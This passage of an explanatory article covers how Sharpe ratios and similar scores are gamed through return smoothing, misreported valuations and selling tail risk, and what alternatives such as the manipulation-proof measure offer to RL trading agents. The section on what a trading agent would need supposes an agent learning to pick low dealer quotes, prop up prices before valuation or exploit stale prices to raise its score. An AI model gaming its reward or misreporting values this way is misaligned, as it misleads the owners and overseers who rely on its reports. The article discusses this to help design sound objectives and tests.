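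If the true returns have an average of μ, the reported returns average (θ0 + θ1 + … + θk)μ, which is just μ. The standard deviation does change. If the true returns are independent from month to month, each with a standard deviation of σ, the variances of the separate terms add up, and the reported variance is

(θ0² + θ1² + … + θk²)σ².

The same holds for excess returns if the riskless rate is steady, so smoothing multiplies the Sharpe ratio by 1/√(θ0² + θ1² + … + θk²). In the example, the squared weights sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.62. A fund with an average excess return of 1% a month and a true standard deviation of 4% would report a standard deviation of about 2.5%, and its monthly Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.41.

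Spreading each return evenly over n months multiplies the ratio by √n, which is the most that n weights can achieve.

### Annualizing a smoothed record

Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get an annual one assumes that returns have no serial correlation. Smoothed returns are serially correlated because one month's report contains some of the same true returns as the next. In the example, reported returns have a correlation of 0.21/0.38 = 0.55 when they are one month apart and 0.10/0.38 = 0.26 when they are two months apart.

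Lo's correction replaces √12 with

12 / √(12 + 2(11ρ1 + 10ρ2 + … + ρ11)),

where ρ1 is the correlation between returns one month apart, ρ2 the correlation between returns two months apart, and so on. A year contains 11 pairs of neighboring months, 10 pairs of months that are two apart, and so on down to one pair, and each pair adds to the variance of the year's total if its returns are correlated. When all the correlations are zero, the formula gives √12 again. In the example it gives 2.21.

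| | Monthly ratio | Annual ratio, using √12 | Annual ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reported returns | 0.41 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

The usual method overstates the annual ratio by 57%, close to the 65% Lo found for a real hedge fund. The correction removes nearly all of the error, regardless of why the returns are smooth. It would remove much less for a fund whose losses took years to appear in its reported returns, because even its annual returns would be smooth.

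### Stale prices, discretion and false reports

A fund can smooth its returns unintentionally by holding many assets that rarely trade. Each asset's recorded price stands still for days and then makes the whole move at once, so its own returns aren't smoothed. But the assets catch up on different days, which smooths the fund's returns. Suppose the assets all move together, each has a 50% chance of trading on any given day, and the fund values each one at its last traded price. The fund then records half of today's move today, a quarter tomorrow, an eighth the day after, and so on. These weights multiply its daily Sharpe ratio by √3, or about 1.73. Getmansky and colleagues conclude that illiquid assets are the most likely explanation for the serial correlation in hedge fund returns.

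Managers may also have discretion over valuations. If an asset has no recent price, a manager might ask several dealers for quotes, discard any that look wrong and average the rest. Throwing out one low quote can turn a small monthly loss into a small gain. Some managers use discretion even when market prices exist. Cici, Kempf and Puetz (2013), in *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions*, found that hedge funds' valuations differed from closing prices for about 7% of their stock positions. The differences became more common after an adviser started reporting to a commercial database, where potential investors could see the results.

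False reports can make returns as smooth as the trader likes. Take the invented $1 million fund from the start, whose monthly excess returns averaged 1%, and suppose its manager simply reports 1% every month. (The last column adds the monthly differences and ignores compounding.)

| Month | True excess return | Reported excess return | Overstatement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | −1% |
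| 2 | −2% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 1% | −1% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | −1% |
| 5 | −1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

By the end of June, the reported value matches the true value again, but smoothing has raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to infinity. An investor who bought in at the end of the second month would have overpaid by about 2%.

*A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry* (Bollen and Krepely, 2006) describes a similar case at National Australia Bank, where currency options traders entered false transactions to hide losses and meet the profit targets that determined their pay. In October 2002 they made about A$8.9 million but reported only about A$1 million, and the understatement cancelled an earlier overstatement. Over the next 14 months they overstated their results nine times, and in five of those months they reported a profit when they had made a loss. The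 bank announced losses of A$360 million in January 2004.

Bollen and Krepely also examined 53 fraud cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against hedge funds. At least 34 involved misrepresented returns, and none of the SEC's reports mentioned a fund that undervalued its assets. They infer that dishonest managers delay reporting losses but report gains in full.

Delaying the reporting of both gains and losses raises a Sharpe ratio more than delaying losses alone. Suppose a fund is equally likely to gain 5% or lose 3% each month, which gives it a true ratio of 0.25. Reporting half of every loss a month late raises the reported ratio to 0.30, and doing the same with gains too raises it to 0.35. A manager who cared only about the ratio would therefore hold back gains as well. The managers in the SEC's cases presumably wanted fees and deposits, which depend on the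 level of returns.

### The missing small losses

*Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (Bollen and Pool, 2009) contains the best-known evidence of misreporting. Bollen and Pool pooled the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses, with a sharp break at zero. According to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008), an earlier stage of the research covered more than 215,000 returns from over 4,200 funds between 1994 and 2005, and nearly 10% of the returns appeared distorted.

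The details are consistent with managers rounding small losses up. The break was absent in the three months before an audit and in funds that held easily traded assets such as common stock. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool used two-month returns, as it would if managers reversed the overstatement the following month.

Other researchers have found innocent explanations. Jorion and Schwarz point out in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?* that hedge funds charge performance fees on gains but not on losses. A 20% fee turns gains between 0% and 1% into gains between 0% and 0.8%, which packs them 25% more densely just above zero. When Jorion and Schwarz added the fees back, the break vanished for funds that buy and short stocks. For funds with less liquid assets, the break shrank, and they attribute what remained to the assets themselves.

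*Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) attributes the break at zero in the distribution of returns to dividends and other income. In 12,412 quarterly returns of Australian pension funds, total returns had the break, but changes in asset values, where manipulated valuations would have appeared, did not. Stocks that had fallen in price paid more income on average, which lifted some small losses above zero. Chan found the same break in the returns of listed American stocks, whose prices fund managers do not report.

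So the break alone is poor evidence of misreporting, and the 10% figure is probably too high. The break's disappearance before audits is stronger evidence, because fees and dividends don't stop when an audit is due. But changing a return from −0.1% to +0.1% hardly affects a standard deviation of several percent, so if the managers in Bollen and Pool's sample did misreport, they were avoiding the appearance of a loss more than raising their Sharpe ratios.

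### Private equity and private credit

The argument has since shifted to private markets, where appraisals matter far more. Most companies that private equity funds own have no stock market price, and private credit funds lend to companies directly.

Cliff Asness, a co-founder of the investment firm AQR, accuses private funds of "volatility laundering" in *Interview with Cliff Asness of AQR Capital Management* (Imerman, 2026). In the 2008 financial crisis, private equity indices fell at most about 28%, while small, cheap listed companies fell about 55%. Private equity funds usually own similar companies with more debt, so Asness doubts they really did better. AQR sells competing investments, but others have reached similar conclusions. Institutional Investor's *New analysis suggests PE funds are more volatile we think* reports that the investor Dan Rasmussen estimated private equity's true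 volatility to be close to AQR's own estimate of 20% to 25% a year.

Estimates that use only the reported returns are lower. Ostroff (2026) reverses the smoothing statistically in *永续基金指数收益平滑处理分析*, a note from the data company PitchBook that a Chinese site reposted. The largest effect was in real estate, where volatility rose from 3.0% to 5.4%. With the same average return, that would cut the Sharpe ratio by 44%. But this method can recover only price changes that eventually reach the appraisals, so it misses a brief fall that appraisers wait out.

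The main disagreement is over whether such a fall should count as risk. *Reframing private-equity risk*, from Wellington, another large investment firm, accepts that reported volatility understates risk and that investors may need to adjust it upwards. But it objects to using stock market volatility instead, because stock prices move more than the value of the underlying businesses. It estimates that the volatility of business values lies between reported volatility and stock market volatility, which are more than seven percentage points apart. In the Kent Clark Center's *Public and Private Equities*, a poll of economists, John Cochrane partly agrees. He uses the phrase "volatility laundering" but adds that some of the ignored price changes later reverse.

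Wellington's argument might justify a lower risk estimate for an investor who will never have to sell early. It doesn't justify comparing a private fund's Sharpe ratio with a stock fund's, because only the stock fund's ratio would include temporary price changes.

In private credit, lenders can also postpone the loss itself. If a company owes $100 million at 10% interest and cannot pay, the lender can let it add the interest to the debt. The loan still counts as healthy, and after three years the company owes $133 million. Asness argues that arrangements like this make reported default rates look too low. Allianz Trade's *Public vs private equity* explains that large investors like senior private loans, which borrowers must repay first, because they pay a steady cash yield, their value barely moves and losses have been low. Of these attractions, only the cash yield is independent of the lender's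 own valuations, and it too needs checking where borrowers can pay interest with more debt.

### Detecting smoothed returns

The obvious test for smoothing is to look for serial correlation. In a record of 60 months, chance typically moves a measured correlation by about 0.13, so the 0.55 in the worked example would be hard to miss. But serial correlation can come from illiquid holdings as well as dishonest reporting. Bollen and Krepely found significant positive serial correlation in almost 40% of funds that specialized in distressed companies or emerging markets.

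They therefore designed a narrower test, which checks whether returns carry over into the next month mainly after losses. In simulations with ideal information, it caught 80% of the funds that delayed losses when it had ten years of data, but only 33% when it had three. Among real funds, it flagged 5%. If the test allowed the customary 5% rate of false alarms, it would have flagged about as many by chance. But the flagged funds tended to have large and volatile flows of investors' money, which suggests that the flags were not all due to chance.

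The bias ratio, which the risk manager Adil Abdulali devised in the early 2000s, looks for missing small losses instead. With σ as the standard deviation of the fund's returns, it is

(number of returns from 0 to +σ) / (1 + number of returns from −σ to 0).

Suppose a five-year record has 24 returns in the upper range and 15 in the lower. The bias ratio adds one to the lower count, so it is 24/16, or 1.5. If the manager nudges five of the small losses above zero, the ratio rises to 29/11, or about 2.6.

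The two tests catch different behavior. Reporting a few small losses as small gains hardly affects serial correlation. If the true returns in the worked example follow a bell curve, smoothing them raises the bias ratio only from about 1.3 to 1.45, which would not look suspicious. The bias ratio also gives false alarms. Treasury bills score very high because they almost never lose money, and hedge funds that hold mortgage-backed securities average about 7.7, compared with 1.3 for those that hold stocks. Another warning sign is the doubt ratio, which is extremely high when returns are implausibly steady (Rácz, 2019, *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*).

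Tests like these are useful for deciding whom to investigate. The SEC (2011) announced cases against three advisory firms after screening hedge funds for returns that did not fit their strategies. Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (2010) reports that one warning sign, returns that look random, appeared in 51% of funds charged with reporting violations and 23% of funds without known problems. If one fund in 20 misreported, only about a tenth of the funds with this sign would have misreported.

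### What a trading agent would need

To smooth its returns, an agent would have to choose assets that rarely trade, influence the prices used to value its account, or control when the account records a gain. Most training simulations allow none of these. For example, Sood and colleagues' agents divided their money among stock market sectors, and the simulation revalued their holdings at market prices at each step, so every loss counted immediately and in full.

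The training data could still contain smoothed returns. Many price databases repeat the last known price on days without a trade. In such data, a portfolio of rarely traded shares would have a high daily Sharpe ratio. An agent could learn to prefer these shares without learning why they look safe. In a simulation with market impact, an agent with a large position might also learn to buy a few shares just before each valuation to hold the price up.

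A language model that helped to run a private fund would have more opportunities to smooth returns, since it might choose between dealers' quotes or decide when to sell a company at a profit. There seems to be no published case of a trained trading agent smoothing its returns, and the experiments in earlier sections did not test for it. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by letting an agent value part of its own portfolio from a range of quotes. They could train some copies on the Sharpe ratio and others on log growth, which depends only on the first and last valuations, and see which copies pick low quotes in good months.

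Smoothing can put more assets under the agent's control, although it does not by itself make the agent richer. If a program sets the agent's leverage to target 10% annual volatility, but estimates volatility from monthly returns smoothed as in the worked example, the agent's positions will be 1.62 times too large. The account's true volatility will be about 16%, and if the strategy is profitable, the account will usually grow faster than its owner intended.

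## Can an objective ignore size and still resist gaming?

A score can ignore portfolio size and still resist most kinds of gaming, but only if it gives up leverage invariance. Ingersoll and Welch, with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, worked out such a score in 2007. They called it a manipulation-proof measure because a trader without skill or information cannot expect to raise it by changing the portfolio. An agent that maximizes this measure wants more leverage up to a certain point, so it has a limited reason to grow.

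### Four conditions and four properties

Rácz lists the conditions they started from:

1. The measure gives each portfolio a single score.
2. The score depends on percentage returns, not on the portfolio's value in money.
3. Uninformed investors cannot expect to raise their score by departing from a benchmark, such as a stock index, but informed investors can.
4. The score is consistent with standard theories of how markets set prices.

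The second condition is size invariance. The conditions rule out leverage invariance and lead to a score with four properties.

To resist gaming, the score must increase whenever one return increases and the others stay the same. The Sharpe ratio lacks this property, so an agent can sometimes raise the ratio by throwing money away.

The score must also be concave, meaning that each extra percentage point of return adds less than the one before. A fair bet then lowers the expected score, because a loss subtracts more than an equal gain adds. This stops an agent from raising its score by taking risks that add no expected return, or by borrowing without limit.

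The score must be separable over time, meaning that it is a sum of one term for each period. Later trades then can't change the term for a bad January, so that month doesn't affect which portfolio is best in June. Under the Sharpe ratio, by contrast, a manager with a poor record could raise the ratio by tripling the fund's volatility.

Finally, each term must be a power of the return, as in power utility. This makes the score consistent with market prices, as an example after the formula will show.

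### The formula and a crash

For each period, divide one plus the fund's return by one plus the riskless return, and call the result y. With T periods of Δt years each, and a risk aversion of ρ, the score is

Θ = ln[(y1^(1−ρ) + y2^(1−ρ) + … + yT^(1−ρ)) / T] / ((1 − ρ)Δt).

The logarithm and the division turn the average into an annual rate. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) explains that this makes the score equivalent to a riskless rate of return. A fund with a score of 5% is as good as a riskless asset that pays five percentage points more than Treasury bills.

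The hypothetical insurance seller earns 0.5% in a calm month but has a 1% chance each month of losing 49.5%, and the riskless rate is zero. In 60 calm months every y is 1.005, so the score is 12 × ln 1.005, or 6.0% a year, whatever the value of ρ. If one of the 60 months has a crash and ρ is 3, each calm month contributes 1.005^(−2) = 0.990 and the crash contributes 0.505^(−2) = 3.921. The average is 1.0389 and its logarithm is 0.0382. Dividing the logarithm by −2 and multiplying by 12 gives a score of −22.9% a year.

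| Crashes in 60 months | Probability | Monthly Sharpe ratio | Log growth per year | Θ with ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Unlimited | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| One | 33% | −0.05 | −7.8% | −22.9% |
| Two | 10% | −0.13 | −21.5% | −50.5% |

Θ is about −11% a year when averaged over all possible five-year records. Holding cash scores zero, so an agent that knew the odds would not sell this insurance.

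The difference is even greater if the agent loses everything. *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio* (2011) shows that a fund can have a very high Sharpe ratio even after losing all its money. For example, a fund that gains 10% a month for 59 months and then loses everything has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.58, or 2.0 annualized. The fund's Θ is minus infinity for any ρ above 1.

### Why selling options does not help

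Ingersoll and Welch choose ρ by dividing the benchmark's expected excess return by its variance, using log returns. For the stock index discussed earlier, with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%, ρ is 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4.

The ratio q/p is the price of a dollar in a given state of the world divided by that state's probability. In that market, q/p is proportional to the index's final value raised to the power −4.4. An agent that maximizes expected power utility does best with a payoff proportional to q/p raised to the power −1/ρ. With ρ = 4.4, the exponents multiply to 1 and the best payoff is proportional to the index itself, so any option trade at the model's prices can only lower the expected score.

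The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio in the same market lost 112% when the index fell by 30%. At that scale its expected Θ is minus infinity.

Selling options can still raise Θ if buyers overpay for them, but that isn't gaming.

### A limited reason to grow

Suppose an agent runs a strategy with expected return μ and volatility σ at a leverage of f, and the riskless rate is r. Its log excess return averages f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2 a year. If log returns follow a bell curve, the formula for Θ adds (1 − ρ)f²σ²/2 to this average, so

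Θ = f(μ − r) − ρf²σ²/2.

Maillard derives the same penalty for risk, which is ρ times half the variance. The score is highest at

f* = (μ − r)/(ρσ²),

which is Kelly's leverage divided by ρ. As ρ approaches 1, Θ becomes log growth above the riskless rate. (The formula is undefined at exactly 1, because it divides by zero.)

The table applies this to the quiet strategy from the discussion of leverage, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 1%. The riskless rate is 4%.

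| ρ | Best leverage | Volatility | Log growth per year | Median value of $1 million after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 54% | $221 million |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 41.5% | $63 million |
| 3 | 33 | 33% | 31.8% | $24 million |
| 4 | 25 | 25% | 25.9% | $13 million |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 13.5% | $3.9 million |

A Sharpe maximizer would be indifferent between these rows. An agent scored on Θ with ρ = 3 prefers the row where it borrows $32 for every dollar of its own, which yields 56% of the highest possible growth above the riskless rate. So a designer who replaces the Sharpe ratio with Θ to prevent gaming also gives the agent a reason to enlarge its positions. The agent still has no direct reason to want deposits, because the score ignores the size of its capital.

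The designer can weaken the incentive to borrow by choosing a higher ρ, but no single value is obviously right. Rácz says that Ingersoll and Welch used values between 2 and 4 because these correspond to leverage between about 1.75 and 0.75, which covers most funds. Maillard reports that Morningstar uses 3 in a very similar measure.

The choice of ρ can affect a fund's rank considerably. When Rácz ranked 32 Hungarian funds on their returns from 2010 to 2017, one fund came eighth with ρ = 2, scoring 4.4%, and sixteenth with ρ = 4, scoring just below zero.

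### Short records and clipped rewards

The measure is manipulation-proof only in expectation. The insurance seller still has a 55% chance of five calm years, which would give it a score of 6.0%, compared with zero for holding cash. An agent trained only on calm years would learn to sell the insurance, as it would under log growth.

Because the measure is separable over time, it is easy to turn into a reward. At each step the agent can receive

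(y^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ),

and for an episode of fixed length, the record with the highest total also has the highest Θ. This needs no running averages like those in the differential Sharpe ratio. But it works only if the agent feels the full force of its losses. With ρ = 3, each insurance premium earns a reward of 0.005 and a crash costs 1.46, so with the true odds the expected reward is negative. If the designer clipped rewards at −0.4 to keep training stable, the expected reward for selling insurance would become positive.

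A good performance measure is not necessarily a good basis for paying human managers. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, unskilled managers can always game pay schemes, even though some performance measures are impossible to manipulate.

The measure also deducts little for mild tail risk. Maillard simulated returns with different amounts of skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. With ρ = 3 and a volatility of 6% a month, the ordinary penalty for risk is 0.54% a month. One unit of negative skewness increases that penalty by about 3%, or 0.016 percentage points a month. The extra penalty is larger when volatility or ρ is higher.

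### Smoothing still helps a little

Rácz states that a manager cannot raise the measure by averaging out reported returns. But an approximation in the same article, which Stephen Brown and colleagues introduced in 2010, implies otherwise. If x is the average log excess return per period and s² is its variance,

Θ ≈ (x − (ρ − 1)s²/2)/Δt.

Smoothing leaves x unchanged if the reported value ends up at the true value, but it reduces s². The score therefore rises whenever ρ is above 1.

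Under the full formula with ρ = 3, the invented $1 million fund has a Θ of 11.2% a year. If its manager reports the same log return every month and the fund ends at the same value, Θ rises to 11.7%. This gain is small compared with the effect on the Sharpe ratio. Log growth is 11.7% above the riskless rate in both cases.

An agent scored on Θ may also accept less final wealth for steadier returns. With ρ = 3 and a riskless rate of zero, it would choose two certain gains of 9% in a row over a certain gain of 20% followed by a certain return of zero, even though $1 would grow to $1.19 instead of $1.20.

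### The doubt ratio

Brown and colleagues used their approximation to look for suspicious funds. Each time ρ increases by one, Θ falls by about s²/2 per period. It therefore reaches zero when ρ is about

1 + 2x/s².

The doubt ratio is the risk aversion at which an investor would be indifferent between the fund and Treasury bills. In practice, Brown and colleagues calculated it from the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3, as Θ(2)/(Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2.

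The stock index in the options example has a doubt ratio of about 9. A ratio in the hundreds means that even an absurdly cautious investor would want the fund, which suggests that the reported risk is too low.

Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and colleagues found 34, or 2%, with doubt ratios significantly above 150. Other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged 27 of the 34. The flagged funds included 7 of the 135 that bet on events such as mergers and 3 of the 65 that aimed to be neutral to the stock market, but only 2 of the 489 that bought and shorted stocks and none of the 125 that traded futures.

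These results are a reason to investigate a fund, but they don't prove cheating. The ratio also misses moderate smoothing. If a fund has an average excess return of 1% a month and a standard deviation of 4%, smoothing its returns with the earlier example's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raises its doubt ratio from about 12 to 31, still far below 150.

The doubt ratio also depends on leverage. For a strategy with leverage f, it equals 2(μ − r)/(fσ²), so a fund that halves its positions doubles its ratio. As a result, an honest fund can look suspicious because it keeps most of its money in Treasury bills, and a dishonest fund can make itself look better by borrowing.

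### Scores that keep leverage invariance

A designer who wants the agent to remain indifferent to leverage might try to repair the Sharpe ratio instead. Cherny and Madan set out a general theory of such scores in 2009, which they called acceptability indices. *Acceptability maximization* (2020) gives their definition. An index must never fall when profits rise in every outcome. Multiplying all profits by the same positive number must leave it unchanged. If two positions both reach some level, any mixture of them must reach it too. (A fourth condition is a technical one about limits.)

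The second requirement makes the objective invariant to both size and leverage, because it doesn't matter whether profits double through more capital or more borrowing. The first requirement stops the agent from discarding money.

But these two requirements together leave the score open to tail-risk selling. Suppose an agent has gained at least 0.5% in every month of its record, and another fund has never gained more than 50% in a month. If the agent's returns are multiplied by 100, they at least match the other fund's every month, so the agent must score at least as high. Multiplying by 100 doesn't change the score, so the same is true of the original record. This argument works against any fund whose gains have a limit. Every score that is both increasing and leverage-invariant must therefore give the top mark to a record with a gain every month, even if the agent earned it by selling insurance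 before a crash.

One acceptability index is a version of the gain-loss ratio, the average profit divided by the average loss, where months without a loss count as zero. This ratio can also be gamed over time because, as with the Sharpe ratio, an agent with a poor record has a reason to borrow and trade at a larger scale. Suppose an agent has made a total profit of $1 after losses of $5, and expects a further profit of $5 and further losses of $5 at its usual scale. Its final ratio would be about 6/10, or 0.6. If it trades at ten times that scale, the ratio would be about 51/55, or 0.93.

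The monotone Sharpe ratio, the highest Sharpe ratio an investor could reach by discarding part of the return, is another acceptability index, as Zhitlukhin proves. If X is the excess return and M is the monotone ratio, then

1/(1 + M²) = the smallest possible average of (1 − cX)²,

where c can be any number and the square counts as zero whenever cX is above 1. All gains above 1/c therefore count the same, so the agent has no reason to discard them and no reason to seek them. The ratio is infinite for a record without losses, and smoothing raises it.

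### Scores that give it up

Several researchers have dropped leverage invariance from the theory. In *Ranking Metrics*, Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026) keep only two requirements. A better outcome must never lower the score, and a mix of a risky position and a certain payoff must not score below the worse of the two. These requirements allow a very wide range of ways to score portfolios, and the paper shows that different choices can rank the same portfolios quite differently.

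Pitera and Rásonyi (2023), in *Utility-based acceptability indices*, propose a score that falls as positions grow. They point out that a scale-invariant index cannot represent an investor's preferences, which is a problem for anyone choosing a portfolio. Their index is the highest risk aversion at which an investor would still accept the position, so doubling every profit and loss halves it. For log returns that follow a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², and a target growth rate of λ, they get

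2(m − λ)/σ²,

which is close to the doubt ratio.

An agent that maximized this index would want only modest growth. If it could choose its leverage, it would choose 2(λ − r)/(μ − r). For the quiet strategy with a growth target of 6%, that is a leverage of 4. The account would grow by 7.9% a year and the index would be 24. At a leverage of 100, where growth is fastest, the index would be about 1. The agent would therefore use far less leverage than the 33 it would choose under Θ with ρ = 3. But this index is easier to game. It is infinite for a record that never falls below the target, and the smoothing weights used above would multiply it by 2.6.

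Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, trained an agent on a quadratic utility because the Sharpe ratio penalizes very large gains. This utility is usually the average return minus ρ/2 times the variance, which nearly equals Θ when returns are small. The reward for a single return still peaks, but the peak is 1/ρ above the average return (33 percentage points when ρ = 3), and that distance stays the same when the agent changes its leverage.

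The agent traded the major currency pairs and earned a compound return of 9.3% after costs over a seven-year test. Its annual information ratio, a measure similar to the Sharpe ratio, was 0.52. Borrageiro and colleagues also gave the agent better inputs and a better learning method than earlier agents had, so we can't tell from the results how much the utility helped.

Quadratic utility is less suitable when an agent can suffer very large losses. With ρ = 3, the insurance record with one crash scores −11.4% a year, only half the penalty under Θ.

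All the scores in the next table are size-invariant. The fourth column shows what the insurance seller scores after 60 calm months.

| Score | Leverage-invariant | Can reward a bad start with more borrowing | Sixty calm months | Smoothing raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Yes |
| Monotone Sharpe ratio | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Yes |
| Gain-loss ratio | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Yes |
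| Quadratic utility, ρ = 3 | No | No | 6.0% | Slightly |
| Manipulation-proof measure, ρ = 3 | No | No | 6.0% | Slightly |
| Log growth | No | No | 6.0% | No |

### Testing the record instead

Another approach is to test whether an unskilled trader could have produced a record. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) subtract the riskless rate and the effect of market movements from each return, then compound what is left. If the trader has no skill, $1 should have an expected final value of $1. The Markov inequality then implies that the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most one in 20. So if a fund turns $1 into $20 after these adjustments, the test rejects the hypothesis of no skill at the 5% level.

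The bound cannot be tighter, because an unskilled manager who copies a skilled one by selling contracts has exactly a one-in-20 chance of multiplying the money by 20. The insurance seller's five calm years turn $1 into only $1.35. An unskilled trader could have up to a 74% chance of doing the same, so the record is almost no evidence of skill.

The test is size-invariant but not leverage-invariant. A low-volatility strategy might take decades to turn $1 into $20, so Foster and colleagues recalculate the record as if the fund had borrowed, and include the cost of insuring against bankruptcy. For Berkshire Hathaway, this gives a p-value of 0.00095, so a company without skill would have at most a 0.095% chance of producing a record that good. But they chose Berkshire because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is not significant.

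*A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* (2011) offers a similar test that corrects for crashes that have not happened yet. It assumes only that, without skill, past returns do not help predict whether the next excess return will be positive or negative on average. Foster and colleagues warn that managers can fool some tests of this kind that use the highest value a fund reached instead of its final value. A manager can follow the market closely in some periods and not in others, which makes the adjusted record look impressive partway through.

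These tests are better for auditing an agent than for training it. An agent rewarded for passing at the 5% level would have to multiply its adjusted capital by 20, and an unskilled agent could gamble everything on a one-in-20 chance of doing so.
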